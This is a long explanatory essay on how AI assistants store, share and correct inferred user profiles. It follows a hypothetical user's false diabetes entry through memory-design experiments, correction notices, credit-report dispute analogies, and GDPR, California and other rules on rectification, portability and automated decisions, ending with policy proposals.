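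The researchers compared four kinds of memory. An agent that kept only records of its past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of the final test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task. One that kept only the rules and summaries drawn from those attempts succeeded on 49.0%, and one that kept both succeeded on 49.3%. The best result, 59.9%, came from a design the researchers call *anti-persistence*, in which the agent keeps the records, writes advice from them when a new task requires it, and then discards the advice.

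Wang and colleagues also isolated the last step by having some agents store the advice for later tasks:

| Model and task | Success when the agent discarded its advice | Success when it stored the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

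Storing its advice hurt the weaker model far more, so the damage may be smaller with today's best models. Checking the advice before saving it helped, but not enough. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, the shopping agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to the anti-persistence agent lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The evidence that errors pass from one rule to the rules derived from it is weaker. The researchers flagged a stored rule if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they had fetched it. Rules derived from a flagged rule were flagged more often in most of the six settings examined, and the largest gap was 55 points. But agents may have fetched some rules mainly on hard tasks, and Wang and colleagues, who describe the link as an association, don't report how many rules were in each group. The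 point about deletion doesn't depend on this evidence, because it follows from how the store works.

These were rules for doing tasks, so applying the result to facts about people is an inference. The result agrees with Liu's finding that notes written from the full record were better than notes written from earlier notes. An assistant built this way would keep Ana's chats, work out what matters for each task and save no entry about diabetes. It might still misread the chat about medicine, perhaps only on some days. Ana would also have no entry to correct, so she would have to add a dated statement to the record itself that the medicine was for her father.

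Most assistants do save entries, and for them the main danger is the old chat. Suppose that a background process rereads Ana's chats every day and has a 5% chance each time of making the same mistake. Over 20 days the chance that the deleted entry comes back is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The 5% figure is invented, and a model that misreads a chat once may misread it every time. Ana can remove the risk by deleting the chat, but then she loses what it told her about the medicine. A saved correction such as "Ana does not have diabetes; she asked for a relative" lets her keep the chat. The correction is still health information, so the assistant should use it only to check new entries and never send it to anyone unless Ana asks.

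### Getting a correction to five recipients

The next task is to reach everyone who has a copy. If five recipients each apply a correction with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the chance that all five do so is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If five companies are told that an entry is false, and each independently has a 90% chance of correcting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one keeps the false entry. If each of the five has also passed the entry to one other company, which is just as reliable but hears of the mistake only from the company that passed it on, the chance that all ten copies are right falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

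Asking recipients to confirm a correction helps a great deal, because the assistant can send a second notice to those that don't reply. If the second notice also works 90% of the time, each recipient has a 99% chance of applying the correction, and all five will apply it about 95% of the time. This assumes that the failures are accidents, such as lost messages. A second notice won't help if a company ignores corrections as a matter of policy.

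A notice must let the recipient find the entry without revealing anything new about the user. The grocery price service in Ana's log received "low-sugar dinners, low budget" with no mention of diabetes, so a message saying "Ana does not have diabetes" would give it new health information. The notice needs only the reference number of the earlier request and an instruction to drop the low-sugar condition. A recipient that has merged the entry into its own summary can't find it by looking up that number, which is another reason for recipients to keep the source of each entry.

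Instead of sending notices, a system can keep one *master copy* that recipients consult each time they need it. Claude's chat assistant and Cowork share a store of this kind. Anthropic points out that a user who corrects a company's old name in one file gets the right name in every later conversation. However, Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use this store.

With a master copy, Ana would make one change and every later lookup would return it. But a mistake would also reach every recipient. The company that keeps the copy would learn each time an insurer or a shop asked about her, and if its servers failed, the meal planner would have to wait or manage without her preferences. Recipients may also save what they looked up, which would again leave scattered copies to correct.

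A master copy suits details that change often and that a recipient needs only briefly, such as foods to avoid. An insurer has to keep a record of the answers it used to set a price, so it will always need a notice of any correction. The two methods can support each other if every copy has an expiry date. If the meal planner's copy expires after seven days and it has to request a new one, a lost notice can cause harm for a week at most.

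Neither method undoes a decision already based on the entry. If an insurer has raised a price because of the diabetes entry, the higher price may remain after the insurer corrects its records, until someone recalculates it. The sender of the notice should therefore ask the recipient whether it used the entry, what it used it for, and whether it will review the result.

### When the person and the system disagree

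Ana's diabetes entry needs a *correction*, because she knows whether she has diabetes and the chat supports her. Suppose the assistant also saves "anxious about money", based on the cheap recipes and a question about overdraft fees. Ana says she is careful with money and rather enjoys being careful. This is a *dispute*, because she rejects the system's conclusion and no document can settle the matter.

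The assistant could respond in four ways.

The system could delete the entry. This is usually the best option for guesses about someone's feelings or character, because the person has better evidence than the system and the system works nearly as well without them. A budget that Ana has stated would help the meal planner more than a guess about her mood.

The system could mark the entry as disputed. This makes sense when somebody else has a legitimate reason to keep it, such as an adviser who wrote it down after a meeting. But a language model may still act on the entry despite the warning. For example, the fairness tags that Ma and colleagues tested only about halved the growth of bias.

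The entry could include Ana's own statement, for example "I compare prices because I like to, and I have savings," so that a recipient can weigh both versions. But this statement reveals more than the original entry did, and Ana shouldn't have to disclose her savings to get rid of a guess that she is nervous.

Alternatively, an entry could stay in the profile but be barred from affecting decisions about insurance, credit or jobs. One participant in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues wanted a simple form of this, the ability to tell the assistant to "shut up" about certain topics. The application has to enforce the bar by withholding the entry, as it does with an entry's permitted uses.

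*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on *contestable AI*, meaning systems designed so that people can challenge what they do. It identifies five features that such a system needs: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to interact with automated decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let the people affected or outsiders examine the system. An edit button provides only a way to interact with decisions. If Ana disputes how the insurance agent ranked her policies, she needs an explanation of the ranking and a person with the authority to change it.

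A complaint form is also not enough to make people feel fairly treated. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested different ways to appeal against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None of them made the decision seem fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to challenge the rules or the use of automation. People who object to an entry such as "anxious about money" may likewise be objecting to an assistant that records their moods. If so, rewording the entry won't satisfy them, and they need a setting that stops the assistant from making such inferences.

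Disputes would be rarer if assistants asked users before changing an entry. Zhang and colleagues propose that when new information contradicts a stored entry, the system should point out the conflict and ask the user what to do. One participant imagined a warning icon that shows the proposed change and asks whether to accept it.

### What credit reports can teach

Credit bureaus have decades of experience handling disputes over records that others use to judge people. In the United States, lenders send information about borrowers to these bureaus, which combine it into reports that they sell to other lenders, landlords and some employers.

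A person who finds a mistake can dispute it with the credit bureau. The bureau passes the dispute to the lender that supplied the information, and the lender checks its records and replies. The bureau normally has 30 days to finish. It must correct or delete an item that proves wrong and delete one that nobody can verify. If the bureau keeps the item, the person can add a short statement to the report. On request, the bureau must tell recent recipients about a deletion or a statement. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the lender certifies that it is accurate, and it must then inform the person.

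Assistants could adopt several of these rules. The rule to delete what nobody can verify would remove any inferred entry whose source chat no longer exists. The rule on returning items would apply when a background process writes "manages diabetes" again a week after Ana removed it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, measured how often credit reports are wrong in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. It recruited 1,001 people, and researchers helped each of them go through their reports from the three national bureaus. The results were:

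- 26% found at least one potentially important error in at least one report and disputed it.
- 21% had a report changed after the dispute.
- 13% had a change in their credit score.
- 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans.

About four in five of those who disputed something got a change. This doesn't prove that every changed item was false, because bureaus also delete items when a lender fails to reply. The difference between the 21% and the 5% is just as relevant to profiles. Most corrections didn't change the category a lender would put the person in, so a company that counts corrected entries will learn little about how much harm it has prevented.

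For a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC interviewed 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed that some of the information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up their disputes.

The comparison with credit reports has limits. They mostly record events that a lender can look up, such as a late payment, but nobody can look up whether Ana is anxious about money. The lender and the bureau are also separate companies, so one can check the other, whereas an assistant that reviews its own guess is likely to reread the same chat in the same way. Review by a human, or at least by a different model that sees Ana's objection and the original chat, would be more independent.

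The FTC's participants also had help that most people lack, and they knew which three bureaus to ask. Without a handoff log, Ana would not know whom to ask. The 21% figure also cannot be used to estimate how many AI profiles contain errors, because credit reports and AI profiles are produced in very different ways.

Credit scoring formulas generally ignore the statements that people add to their reports, so a statement helps only if a human reads it. A language model has an advantage here because it can take Ana's explanation into account. But it can also give the explanation too much weight, which leads to the most common objection to letting people edit their profiles.

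### Will people edit their profiles to deceive?

One argument against letting people edit their profiles is that recipients couldn't trust edited profiles, so the profiles would be worthless to them. For example, a person with diabetes could delete the entry about it before asking for insurance quotes, and someone with large debts could write "has a high income".

Letting people edit their profiles gives them little new ability to lie, though, because they could already give a false answer on the insurer's own form. Insurers deal with this by asking specific questions, requiring customers to answer honestly and checking medical records when they need to. An assistant's guess doesn't replace those checks. Ana's edit makes her profile more accurate, and an insurer that relied on unedited profiles would have accepted the false claim about her.

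How much a recipient should check an entry depends on who would be harmed if it were false. If Ana tells a meal planner that she dislikes mushrooms when she doesn't, only her own dinners get worse, so the planner should accept what she says. A lender could lose money if she misstates her income, so it should ask for a payslip or a signed confirmation from her bank. Ana should be able to dispute, but not edit, a record that belongs to someone else, such as her landlord's note of missed rent.

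Labels help with the middle group. If an entry is labelled "stated by Ana, 18 November", the lender knows that it is her own claim and can decide whether to verify it. Sending the full edit history would reveal too much. A note that Ana had removed an entry about diabetes would give the insurer the suggestion she had corrected, and the insurer might count the correction against her.

The objection is strongest when safety is at stake. A teenager might change their age to avoid protections, or a user in crisis might delete what they said about self-harm. OpenAI handles part of this by separating safety uses from personalisation. Turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using limited context in rare, high-risk situations, and a parent can manage the memory settings of a linked teenager's account. Such an exception can be reasonable if it stays narrow, but information kept for safety can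 be as wrong as any other. If the assistant helps Ana write a crime novel and then records her as a danger to others, she needs someone to review that entry even though she can't delete it herself.

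## What the law requires and what rules have been proposed

The seven steps for correcting Ana's diabetes entry work only if the companies cooperate, and whether the law requires them to depends mostly on where she lives. Suppose she lives in Spain. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) then protects her even if her assistant's maker is in California, because the company offers its service to people in the EU. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. Most duties fall on controllers.

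### A legal ground for each handoff

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for anything it does with personal data, including sending an entry to another company. Three could apply to a user profile: Ana's consent, necessity for a contract with her, and the company's legitimate interests, unless Ana's interests outweigh them. When Ana asks for a week of dinners, the assistant's maker can plausibly argue that it had to send her food preferences to do what she asked. The argument is much weaker for "has a low income", which a meal planner doesn't need.

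Health information needs a further justification because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. Neither an ordinary contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions. A commercial assistant will therefore usually need Ana's explicit consent for a specified purpose, and her request for dinner ideas does not count as explicit consent to send "manages diabetes" to anyone.

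In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, so it makes no difference that the entry is false. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines contains health data about the customer, even though the seller can't be certain who will take them. Ana's question about her father's medicine is similar, so the chat may well have been health data before the assistant drew any conclusion from it. Whether "low-sugar dinners" is health data is less clear. The Court counts information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact as sensitive, but many healthy people also avoid sugar.

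Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in Europe but turns the feature on by default, which may not meet this standard unless users have agreed at some other point, such as when they signed up.

If a company wants to use data for a new purpose without fresh consent, it has to consider how the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. This test is close to a legal version of contextual integrity. Passing data from a chat about a father's medicine to an insurance comparison does badly on nearly all of these factors. New America objects that agents recombine data to meet whatever the user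 asks, which makes it almost impossible to define purposes in advance. The objection is fair for a purpose as broad as "helping the user", but the company can define a narrower one each time Ana makes a request.

### What Ana can demand

These are the main rights she could use, with the article numbers she would cite in a request:

| Right | What Ana can require | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access (15) | A free copy of her data, with its purposes, source, storage period and recipients, normally within a month | Other people's rights; the company can refuse excessive requests |
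| Rectification (16) | Correction of inaccurate data, or a supplementary statement if it is incomplete | Accuracy depends partly on the purpose |
| Erasure (17) | Deletion if, for example, the company no longer needs the entry or had no right to process it | Legal obligations, legal claims and a few other exceptions |
| Restriction (18) | A halt to most uses of an entry while the company checks whether it is accurate | The company can go on storing it |
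| Notice to recipients (19) | A message about the correction or deletion to every recipient | Impossible or disproportionately difficult cases |
| Portability (20) | Data she provided, in a machine-readable format, sent straight to another company where technically feasible | Applies only under consent or a contract; generally excludes inferences |

The right of access already covers much of what would be in the handoff log that the main products lack. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court held that a company must name the actual recipients to a person who asks, unless it can't identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Article 14 also requires a recipient that is itself a controller, and that got the data from somebody other than the person concerned, to tell that person what kind of data it has and where the data came from, within a month at the latest. The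 insurance agent should therefore tell Ana about the diabetes entry without being asked, unless she already has this information or an exception applies.

The duty to notify recipients applies whether or not a product has a button for it. But it covers corrections "carried out in accordance with Article 16", and a company could argue that someone who edits a memory in the settings has not invoked a legal right. The better reading is that Article 16 covers corrections however the person asks for them. Until a court confirms this, Ana would be safer sending a short written request that cites Articles 16 and 19.

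### Correcting an opinion

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. An entry such as "anxious about money" is therefore Ana's personal data even though the assistant made it up, and she can get a copy.

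The law is less settled on whether she can have it changed. The Court explained in the same ruling that a candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers, because a wrong answer accurately records what the candidate knew on the day. A company could likewise argue that "anxious about money" accurately records what its system concluded. In *YS* (2014), a case about residence permits, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not personal data, partly because applicants could have used a right to correct it to reargue their applications.

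The argument is weaker when the assistant words its guess as a fact. "User has a low income" is a claim about Ana's earnings that a payslip can disprove. "On 3 November the system guessed that Ana might be on a budget" would be harder to challenge as inaccurate, and much less harmful. For guesses about her mood or character, Ana may do better to request erasure on the ground that the company doesn't need them.

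### Why portability usually leaves guesses behind

The right of access covers all personal data "concerning" a person, whereas the right to portability covers data the person "has provided". Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes the latter as data supplied by the person in *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*. According to Legiscope's *GDPR Article 20 Data Portability*, "provided" data includes more than what someone has typed into a form. The European regulators' 2017 guidelines include data a company observes as people use its service, such as a search history, but exclude what the company infers from it.

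People need access to everything, including the guesses, to check what an organisation believes about them. Portability lets them reuse what they contributed and change provider, and as regulators read it, it doesn't require a company to give its own analysis to a rival. So Ana can take her chats with her, and almost certainly "user is vegetarian" if she said so, but she has no right to have the company's guess that she "has a low income" transferred. A background summary that mixes statements and guesses in one sentence is harder to classify, and the guidelines were written years before such summaries existed.

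Existing rights and tools narrow this gap in practice. Ana can request a copy of the inferred entries under the right of access and paste them into a new assistant. The import tools from Google and Anthropic already go further than Article 20 requires, because they request the old assistant's whole summary. Direct transfer, which Article 20 requires, is still rare. DTI wrote in March 2026 that it was hard to imagine technical feasibility still being a plausible excuse.

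### Scores, decisions and explanations

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review, give their view and contest the result. An automatic refusal of insurance probably has a significant enough effect to qualify, while a dull menu clearly does not.

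Two rulings extend the rule to companies that supply information for another company's decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, because otherwise the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't have one.

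An insurance agent that sends insurers a risk rating for Ana would be in much the same position as the credit agency. This is harder to say of an assistant that sends a single entry, such as "Manages diabetes", because the entry isn't a score. But an insurer's software might reject her based on that entry, and the reasoning about a gap in protection would then fit her case well. No ruling has yet applied that reasoning to an assistant's memory.

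In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. It might be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome, a comparison developers can make by editing one attribute of a profile. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

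A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software had flagged them for fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human involvement, because it hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

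### Who answers for which part of the chain

Few rulings deal with AI agents directly, so lawyers have to work from cases about older technology.

| What happens | Fairly settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pastes a summary into a new assistant | She is exempt because her use is personal; the new provider is a controller for what it does with the text | Whether the old provider must tell the new one about later corrections |
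| Her assistant sends entries to an agent | The agent's operator is a controller if it uses them for its own purposes | Whether the assistant's maker is a controller for the choice of entries, and whether the two are jointly responsible |
| A tool stores a copy | A tool that only follows instructions is a processor; one that pursues its own purposes is a controller | Which of these a tool is when it keeps requests to "improve the service" |

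When Ana pastes the summary into a rival's service, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal and household activity covers her. It wouldn't cover her if she were pasting notes about clients for work, and it never covers the companies. The weak point is getting corrections to the rival. Because the old provider gave the summary to Ana, it can argue that the rival is not one of its recipients and that it doesn't have to notify the rival of corrections.

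When the assistant sends the entries, its maker might say that it was only carrying out Ana's instructions, as a processor. That argument is hard to accept if she asked for dinners and the system chose by itself to send "manages diabetes". Under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller. The closest precedent is *Fashion ID* (2019), about an online shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages. The Court held the shop jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. If the same reasoning applies to an assistant with built-in connections, its maker would share responsibility with the recipient for sending the entries, and Ana could exercise her rights against either company.

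When a tool stores a copy of the profile, the contract between the companies matters a great deal. A processor may act only on documented instructions and must delete or return the data when its service ends. It needs authorisation to bring in another processor and is fully liable to the controller if that processor fails in its duties. Google says third-party apps handle Gemini data under their own policies, which suggests that it regards them as separate controllers. Each would then need its own legal ground for using the data, and Ana would have to seek a correction from each one.

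Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask who is liable if an agent corrupts information during a handoff. Article 82 of the GDPR partly answers this question. A person who suffers damage can claim the full amount from any controller involved in the same unlawful processing, unless that controller proves that it was not responsible in any way. The companies can then divide the amount among themselves. They would probably dispute whether writing a memory entry, sending it and using it count as the same processing.

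Ana's father is in the worst position. His daughter may discuss his health under the household exemption, but the assistant's maker then holds health data about a man who hasn't consented, and none of the other exceptions in Article 9 fits well. Read strictly, Article 9 would let an assistant remember almost no conversations about a sick relative. Regulators have not insisted on this reading, and a narrower rule that let the assistant keep such information only to help with the relative's care would be easier to defend.

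### Europe's proposed amendments

Some of these rights may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Turki reports that more than 100 civil society groups called it an attempt to dismantle protections covertly.

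One amendment would let companies charge for or refuse an access request from someone who "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect Ana, who might want her records mainly to argue with an insurer. Her motive is irrelevant under present law. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dental patient could have his records free of charge even though he wanted them for a malpractice claim.

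Opinions differ on how much the amendment would change. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq calls its practical effect speculative, because a company would still have to prove that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. According to Turki, it concluded that the Uber drivers who obtained their data in 2023 would have had a harder time. The institute represents one side of the dispute, but it is right that people often need the records before they can tell whether they have a data protection complaint or some other kind.

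Another amendment would make it easier for companies to argue that a contract required an automated decision. At present, it can count against them that a human could have made the decision equally well. Under the Commission's text, that alone would no longer defeat the argument. An insurer could more easily defend automatic refusals, although the applicant's right to human review would remain important.

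The EU's member governments have resisted parts of the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council draft in spring 2026 appeared to remove the Commission's changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that their position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training.

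Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses over 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's GDPR and ePrivacy provisions. Final negotiations can't begin until Parliament agrees on a position, so for now the rights in the table above apply unchanged.

### California's right to correct, and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. If Ana lived in California, she would rely on the state's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and to those that deal heavily in personal data. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends or attitudes. This makes it clearer than the GDPR, under which it took a court case about an accountancy exam to establish that an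 inference such as "has a low income" counts. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people can obtain inferences a business has generated internally, although the business need not reveal its algorithm.

Since January 2023, Californians have been able to demand that businesses correct personal information about them. A business may delete a disputed entry instead of correcting it if deleting it doesn't harm the person. If the business refuses to correct health information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words. Rules that took effect in January 2026 also require businesses to make sure corrected information stays corrected. This is relevant to an assistant that might use the same chat to write "manages diabetes" again after a correction.

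These rights have gaps when one agent hands a profile to another. A business must pass a correction on to its service providers and contractors, but it doesn't have to notify every independent company that received the entry, which the GDPR would require. The right to deletion covers information collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that its own guesses about the consumer are exempt. The right to a portable format has a similar limit, so Californians who move to a rival assistant are in roughly the same position as Europeans.

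About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and most let people get a portable copy of data they provided. Utah's Digital Choice Act goes further, but its portability duties apply to social media services, according to DTI. Similar bills in other states follow the same model. Minnesota's law is more useful for contesting a decision. Since July 2025, Minnesotans profiled for a decision about insurance, housing, credit or a job have been able to question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

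A profile could also fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law behind the dispute procedure that credit bureaus follow. Under the Act, a "consumer report" can be any communication about a person's character, personal characteristics or way of living that a company expects others to use in deciding whether to give the person credit, insurance or a job. A message telling an insurer that someone "manages diabetes" might count as a consumer report.

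It is harder to establish that the sender is a "consumer reporting agency", which must regularly assemble or evaluate such information, for a fee or cooperatively, in order to supply reports to third parties. An assistant's maker would say that it assembles information to help its users and sends it only when they ask. In *Zabriskie v Fannie Mae* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted a related argument from Fannie Mae, whose software helped lenders assess borrowers. That argument would be much harder to make for an insurance-comparison agent that insurers pay to send them ready-made customer profiles. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates candidates for employers, claiming that it is a consumer reporting agency. Whether the Act applies to assistants is therefore arguable at best, and depends more on how a company earns its money than on what its assistant's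 memory contains.

### What regulators have done about assistants and agents

Regulators have said more about chatbots in general than about profiles. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a proper legal ground for processing users' data. Storing personal data in an assistant's memory also requires a legal ground. In March 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his children. His complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, but it concerns an answer the model produced, not a stored entry.

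The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, stressing that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The report is forward-looking and doesn't set binding rules. Spain's data protection authority issued guidance in February that includes agents' memory among the risks to manage.

Britain amended its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives companies more freedom to make significant automated decisions, as long as people can get human review and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that rely on special-category data, so an insurer that used Ana's diabetes entry would benefit less from the change.

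In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions and about how the companies use and share information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. None of these steps determines how certain a company must be before it saves a guess about a user, or how far it must go to track down a false one.

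### Proposals for better control

New America orders its recommendations on the reasoning that moving a profile is of little use to people who can't see what is in it. AI companies would first have to give users plain-language disclosures when they connect an agent to a service, and dashboards for viewing, editing and deleting memories across services. Sensitive memories, such as those about health or money, would expire unless the user extended them, and agents would offer a memory-free mode in medicine, law and public services. Companies and government agencies would update consent rules for tasks that involve several services.

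New America's next group of measures concerns the connections between agents. Companies would store each user's memories separately for each session and tool, tie data to a purpose that the system checks at every access, and sign a log of each action. US agencies would write standards for protocols such as MCP. These measures come before New America's call for portable memory with revocable permissions for each topic and a way to dispute and override important decisions.

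Nobody can currently follow an entry from one service to the next, and these measures address that problem. The best objection is that a dashboard covering every service would need access to every profile. That would make it a target for a thief or a jealous partner, and give considerable power to whoever ran it. New America also concedes that companies may resist or co-opt the standards and that governments may lack the will to enforce them. In a cautious version, each service would answer the user's questions separately, and the dashboard would display the replies without storing them.

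The Center for Democracy and Technology wants AI companies to do more through product design. Its Selective Memory tool is meant to show them that users can choose what to move. In a January 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review*, the centre's Miranda Bogen and Ruchika Joshi argued that developers should also record where memories come from, separate them by context and set protective defaults. These measures would address the mixing of contexts that sent a question about a father's medicine to an insurance agent. But they depend on companies limiting a feature that makes their products more attractive, and sensitive details can cross any boundary the designers choose. A legal duty to let users select what to export would be narrower and easier to enforce than a duty to separate memories well.

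In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed requiring a controller to explain, before drawing a high-risk inference, why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The inference "has a low income" would fail the first requirement, because a request for recipes is not an acceptable basis for judging an insurance customer.

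The proposal fits credit scoring better than assistant memory. A lender uses one model on thousands of people and can test it, while an assistant makes a different guess about each user from a few lines of chat. The same guess can be harmless in a meal plan but serious in an insurance quote, so it isn't always clear that an inference is high-risk when the assistant saves it. The rule would be more workable if the justification were due at the handoff, when the recipient and purpose are known.

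### Proposals for easier transfer

DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* sets out five principles for making profiles easier to move. AI services would let users download their personal data or send it directly to another service, including the data a service uses to customise its behaviour. Services would also follow an open technical specification on a reciprocal basis, communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms, and vet the other party's privacy and security before a direct transfer.

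The principles address lock-in, and they go further than Article 20 by including customisation data. They are voluntary, and DTI takes no position on whether governments should regulate. The most serious objection, which also applies to DTI's Trust Registry, is that vetting checks the recipient but not whether it needs the entries or whether they are true. A company with a dominant assistant could also use vetting as a pretext to turn away smaller rivals, so whoever runs the checks should be independent of both the sending and receiving companies and publish the criteria.

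Frazier and Joseph, an AI law scholar and a computer scientist, suggest that regulators could require providers to let a user's old agent brief the new one, in a long document or a conversation of thousands of questions, instead of setting a standard format. They argue that two systems can read the same file differently. If one agent notes that a user "prefers emails that get quickly to the point", another might read that as "ignores email niceties". Under their proposal, companies would compete on how well their agents learn from rivals' agents, and the law would not fix a format too early.

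Frazier and Joseph themselves raise several objections, including that the old agent might pass on an employer's secrets and that its maker might train it to teach the new agent badly. More fundamentally, the experiments on retelling suggest that an agent explaining a user from memory produces another set of derived entries, and that hedges are among the first things to disappear. A briefing would be safer as a supplement to the source records, so that the new agent could check a claim such as "has a low income" and find that it came from a request for lentils.

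### Easier switching and the spread of sensitive profiles

The proposals for transfer conflict with those for control. Each switch gives another company a detailed profile, and moving data doesn't delete it from the old service. Erasure is a separate right under the GDPR, so the person has to request it as well. If each company holding a copy has a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, a person who has left copies with five assistants faces a risk of about 9.6% a year, compared with 2% for someone who has deleted four of them. At any realistic rate, more copies mean more risk, which is a reason to offer deletion as part of the move.

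Making transfers difficult can also harm users. New America describes a "context flywheel", in which an assistant becomes harder to leave as it learns more about its user. Frazier and Joseph compare this with mobile phone service before people could keep their numbers, when the nuisance of getting a new number discouraged them from switching companies. A user who can't leave has little power to object to how the assistant treats their profile, so making profiles hard to transfer can reduce privacy as well as competition.

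People also move data even when there is no safe way to do it. DTI reports that many have given OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to their local files and passwords. It calls this "a wildly insecure path" that people take because they value the results. A tool from the start-up Fabric instead converts a downloaded archive into notes for an agent on the user's own computer, so the agent never needs to enter the original accounts. Blocking official exports would probably push more people towards giving agents access to their files and passwords.

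The conflict is worst when users must move either their whole profile or none of it. It is much milder if the import screen leaves sensitive and inferred entries unticked and the user can delete the old copy at the end. The new assistant would then start with less information and have to get the rest from the user, which puts a small company at a disadvantage against a competitor that has years of chats.

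A direct transfer between companies could be better for privacy than the copy-and-paste tools now in use, even though it is easier. The old provider would know what it had sent and to whom, and could check the recipient first. The new company would probably also count as a recipient under Article 19, so if Ana discovered the diabetes entry a month after switching and had the old provider correct it, that provider would have to pass the correction on to the new one.
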